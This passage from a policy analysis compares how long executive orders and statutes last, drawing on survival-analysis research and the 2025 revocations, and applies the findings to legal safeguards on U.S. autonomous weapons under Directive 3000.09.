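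Congress could do something similar for autonomous weapons by setting limits on time, area and type of target. Directive 3000.09 already requires an autonomous weapon to keep to the time and area its commander intended, but the commander chooses the figures. A statute could cap them for each class of weapon, and testers could check whether a drone stopped after 20 minutes or stayed within five kilometres. Congress could go further and, as in the interrogation law, permit only the uses on a published list.

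Such limits would be easier to enforce than a standard of judgment, but the standard would still be needed. A drone that shuts down after 20 minutes can still attack the wrong vehicle in the first minute, and a list of permitted targets does not help if the software mistakes a school bus for an armoured car. Fixed figures would also become outdated faster than the interrogation rules have, because people respond to questioning much as they did in 2006, while the range and speed of drones change every year.

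## What studies find about how long executive orders and statutes last

Executive orders are more durable than their reputation suggests, and statutes are less so. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders signed between 1937 and January 2021, while Congress often cuts or ends programmes that earlier Congresses created. But Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, point out that researchers had not explicitly compared how long the two last. The figures can show whether a rule's survival is unusual, but not how much longer it would last as a statute.

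Research on executive orders starts with Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, whose data Lowande and Poznansky corrected and extended. In research on legislation, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal programmes, and Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied major laws. Jordan Ragusa studied repeals, alone in 2010 and later with Birkhead. These researchers did not all define an ending in the same way.

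| Study | What it followed | What counted as an ending |
|---|---|---|
| Thrower | Executive orders, 1937 to 2013 | Formal revocation |
| Lowande and Poznansky | About 6,500 executive orders, 1937 to January 2021 | Formal revocation |
| Berry and colleagues | 2,059 programmes created from 1971 to 2003 | Termination, with restructuring and budget changes also recorded |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant laws | Any later law that strengthened or weakened the original |
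| Ragusa | Landmark laws, 1951 to 2006 | Repeal of at least one major provision |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Major repeals, 1877 to 2012 | A repeal prominent enough for newspapers or reference works to record |

### How survival analysis works

Simply counting how many rules have ended is misleading, because older rules have had more time to end. An order signed in December 2020 had existed for only a few weeks when Lowande and Poznansky's data stopped.

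Survival analysis lets researchers study how long rules last even when some are still in force at the end of the study. Epidemiologists use it to study how long patients live with an illness, as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) explains. For each year, researchers calculate the hazard, which is the share of rules in force at the start of the year that ended during it. A rule still in force when the study stops counts for the years it was observed and then leaves the calculation, so researchers don't assume that it ended then or that it will last forever. They can then test whether the hazard rises in certain conditions, such as when a new party takes the White House.

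A small difference in a rule's yearly risk of ending can greatly change how long it is likely to last. Suppose each rule in a group has a 5 per cent risk of ending every year. After ten years, about 60 per cent of the rules would remain (0.95 to the tenth power), and half would be gone after 13 or 14 years. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, about 82 per cent would remain after ten years, and it would take about 34 years for half to end.

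### How often presidents revoke executive orders

Lowande and Poznansky find that an order had, on average, an 11 per cent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, or roughly 3 per cent a year. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's own party had controlled Congress at the time. Thrower's explanation for the effect of Congress is that a president whose party controls it has less need to compromise, so the orders tend to be less moderate. But orders signed under a divided Congress can also be revoked. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI on his first day back in office, although Republicans had held the House when Biden signed it.

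The White House has changed parties three times since Directive 3000.09 was issued in 2012. If executive orders faced a 15.5 per cent risk in each of three terms, about 60 per cent would survive all three. The directive is not an executive order, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the directive's survival for fourteen years is unremarkable.

A strict count of formal endings would also record the 2012 directive as ended, because the 2023 version cancelled it while keeping most of its content. Many revocations of executive orders may likewise have left most of the content in place. Presidents of the signer's own party made most of them, and in 29 per cent of cases the signer revoked the order.

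One clear-out of old orders badly distorts the figures. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. His White House described them as "obsolete or inactive", and they had stopped mattering long before he revoked them.

The statistical evidence on what predicts revocation is also shakier than a single set of results suggests. In the supplement to their article, Lowande and Poznansky report that Thrower's data left out 20 revocations and credited 65 to the wrong president. Their results were broadly similar to hers after they corrected the errors, but they could make each main predictor's effect positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other factors the model included. Disagreement between the signing president and the sitting one was the most consistent predictor. Because of this sensitivity,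 they used a simpler method for their own estimates and checked only whether a president revoked each order in the next full term.

Presidents can also amend an order without revoking it. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1 per cent of amendments essentially rewrote an order. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or cohesive Congress or strong public disapproval, and this effect was strongest for revocations. Congress may therefore give a policy some protection just by paying attention to it, which is an argument for the notification laws on Directive 3000.09.

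### Orders whose effects outlast them

Lowande and Poznansky's main finding is that presidents revoked 21 per cent of orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of other orders. Revoking an order of the first kind often achieves little, because the new president cannot recover land that the government has sold or make published secrets secret again.

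Their clearest case is military equipment given to police forces. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered the recall of items such as grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Pentagon had already scrapped much of the equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up old vehicles for target practice. Eighteen months after the revocation, the value of controlled equipment held by police had fallen from $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion.

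A rule on reviewing autonomous weapons has no such protection. It works only while officials keep applying it, so it belongs with the orders that presidents revoke more often. A decision to buy and field 10,000 autonomous drones is harder to undo, because a later administration would have to retire equipment that units had trained with and planned around. On this evidence, loosening a safeguard could have more lasting effects than imposing one.

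Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, offers a different explanation, based on the power of interest groups. A president's action may last if it strengthens its supporters or softens the opposition. Weapons safeguards seem unlikely to last on this account, because the foreign civilians they protect have little influence in Washington, while the companies that sell the weapons have much more.

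### The revocations of 2025

The historical averages may understate the risk a policy now faces when the presidency changes parties. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* examined the twelve presidents from Harry Truman to Obama. Nine reversed three or fewer orders in their first 30 days, and Obama reversed the most in that period, eight. Reagan reversed the most in the first 60 days, 22.

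Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* reports that Trump revoked 91 of Biden's orders in January and February 2025. Biden had signed 162 by the official numbering, so Trump cancelled more than half within six weeks. He revoked 67 of them in a single order. Reagan revoked more than five times as many in a 1986 order, although Lawfare calls Trump's set the largest ever. Trump's revocations were new in their speed and in targeting a recent opponent's policies rather than forgotten orders.

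The increase may have begun with Biden, but it is unclear how many of Trump's orders he revoked. Lawfare reports that he revoked 42 in his first 100 days. Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024) reports that he signed 42 orders in that period, 21 of them aimed directly at revoking Trump's actions. One order can revoke several others, so both could be right, but Lawfare may have confused orders signed with orders revoked.

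*Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026) describes cancelling a predecessor's directives as standard practice that Trump took further. Rudalevige counts 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Trump soon revoked more than 100 directives that several presidents had issued over six decades, so age gave a directive little protection.

Studies limited to executive orders also miss much of the policy on military AI. Data like Thrower's would not include Biden's national security memorandum on AI. Meredith McLain, a political scientist who spoke to Tufts Now (2025), also studies presidential memoranda, including unpublished ones. Outsiders would find it especially hard to count how many of the unpublished ones have ended. In January 2025 Thrower wrote that recent presidents had revoked orders mostly in their first year. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum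 in the seventeenth month of his second term, so a policy that survives a president's first year is not necessarily safe.

### How often Congress ends programmes and changes laws

Berry and colleagues found that federal programmes were often terminated or restructured, contrary to the belief that they never die. Their main predictor of these changes was how far the party make-up of the sitting Congress differed from that of the Congress that created the programme. University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that changes came faster when control of Congress switched parties, and that the number of terminations jumped in Reagan's first year. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre is much like these programmes, since it needs money and staff every year and a new majority might not value it.

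Maltzman and Shipan link later changes in major laws to conditions when the laws were enacted, particularly divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate. They also argue that complex laws are more likely to change, because nobody can be sure at the start how they will work. The Senate committee's framework for autonomous weapons is complex, so by their argument it would be vulnerable to change. But change can also strengthen a law, as when Congress expanded the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons.

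Ragusa found that a law's risk of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily, according to his summary in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010). Carpenter and Lewis predict a similar pattern for government agencies in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, on the theory that politicians abolish an agency only after learning how it performs. Their prediction contradicts the older view that an agency's risk of being abolished only falls with age.

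If the same pattern applied to the 2023 law requiring briefings on Directive 3000.09, its risk of repeal would peak around 2033. The pattern may well not apply, because Ragusa studied landmark laws and the briefing rule is a short clause. It also doesn't reliably predict when any one law will be repealed. For example, Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1989, a year after passing it, according to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*.

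In their longer history of repeals, Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals came in bursts separated by quieter periods. Repeals increased when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. For example, Congress repealed New Deal laws after Republicans won control in 1994 (LSE 2015). A statute can therefore seem secure for decades and then face several years when repeal is more likely.

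### Why the figures cannot settle policy against law

Even if researchers knew the yearly risk that an executive order would be revoked or a statute repealed, comparing the two could mislead because of a selection problem. Congress is more likely to codify a rule that already has broad support, and such a rule might have lasted without a statute.

Another invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 popular rules with a yearly risk of 2 per cent and 100 contested ones with a risk of 5 per cent. Legal form does not affect either risk. Congress codifies 80 of the popular rules but only 10 of the contested ones.

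| Form | Popular rules | Contested rules | Share left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 80 | 10 | 79% |
| Policy | 20 | 90 | 64% |

Statutes can seem much more durable than policies even when law adds nothing, if Congress codifies the measures that already have wide support. The historical record shows some of this pattern. Limits on interrogation had wide support in the Senate when Congress codified them, while bills to restrict the use of cluster munitions failed. But if Congress legislates mainly when it expects a President to resist, statutes will face stronger opponents than policies do, and comparing how long the two last will understate what law adds.

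Counts of formal endings also miss waivers and neglect. The yearly limit on exporting cluster munitions would count as surviving even while Biden was waiving it for Ukraine, and so would a law whose administering office had lost most of its staff.

These statistics also exclude refusals to enforce a law, because they count only repeals. Rudalevige describes how Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the statutory ban on TikTok, which Congress had passed by wide margins and the Supreme Court had upheld. Trump gave a similar order on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials.

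None of these datasets covers AI weapons or Pentagon directives, and the most recent ends in January 2021. A fairer test would follow the same military rule before and after Congress codified it, or compare provisions that negotiators kept in a defence act with similar ones they narrowly dropped. Congress produces both kinds almost every year, but researchers would also need records of waivers and staffing, which the Pentagon often does not publish.
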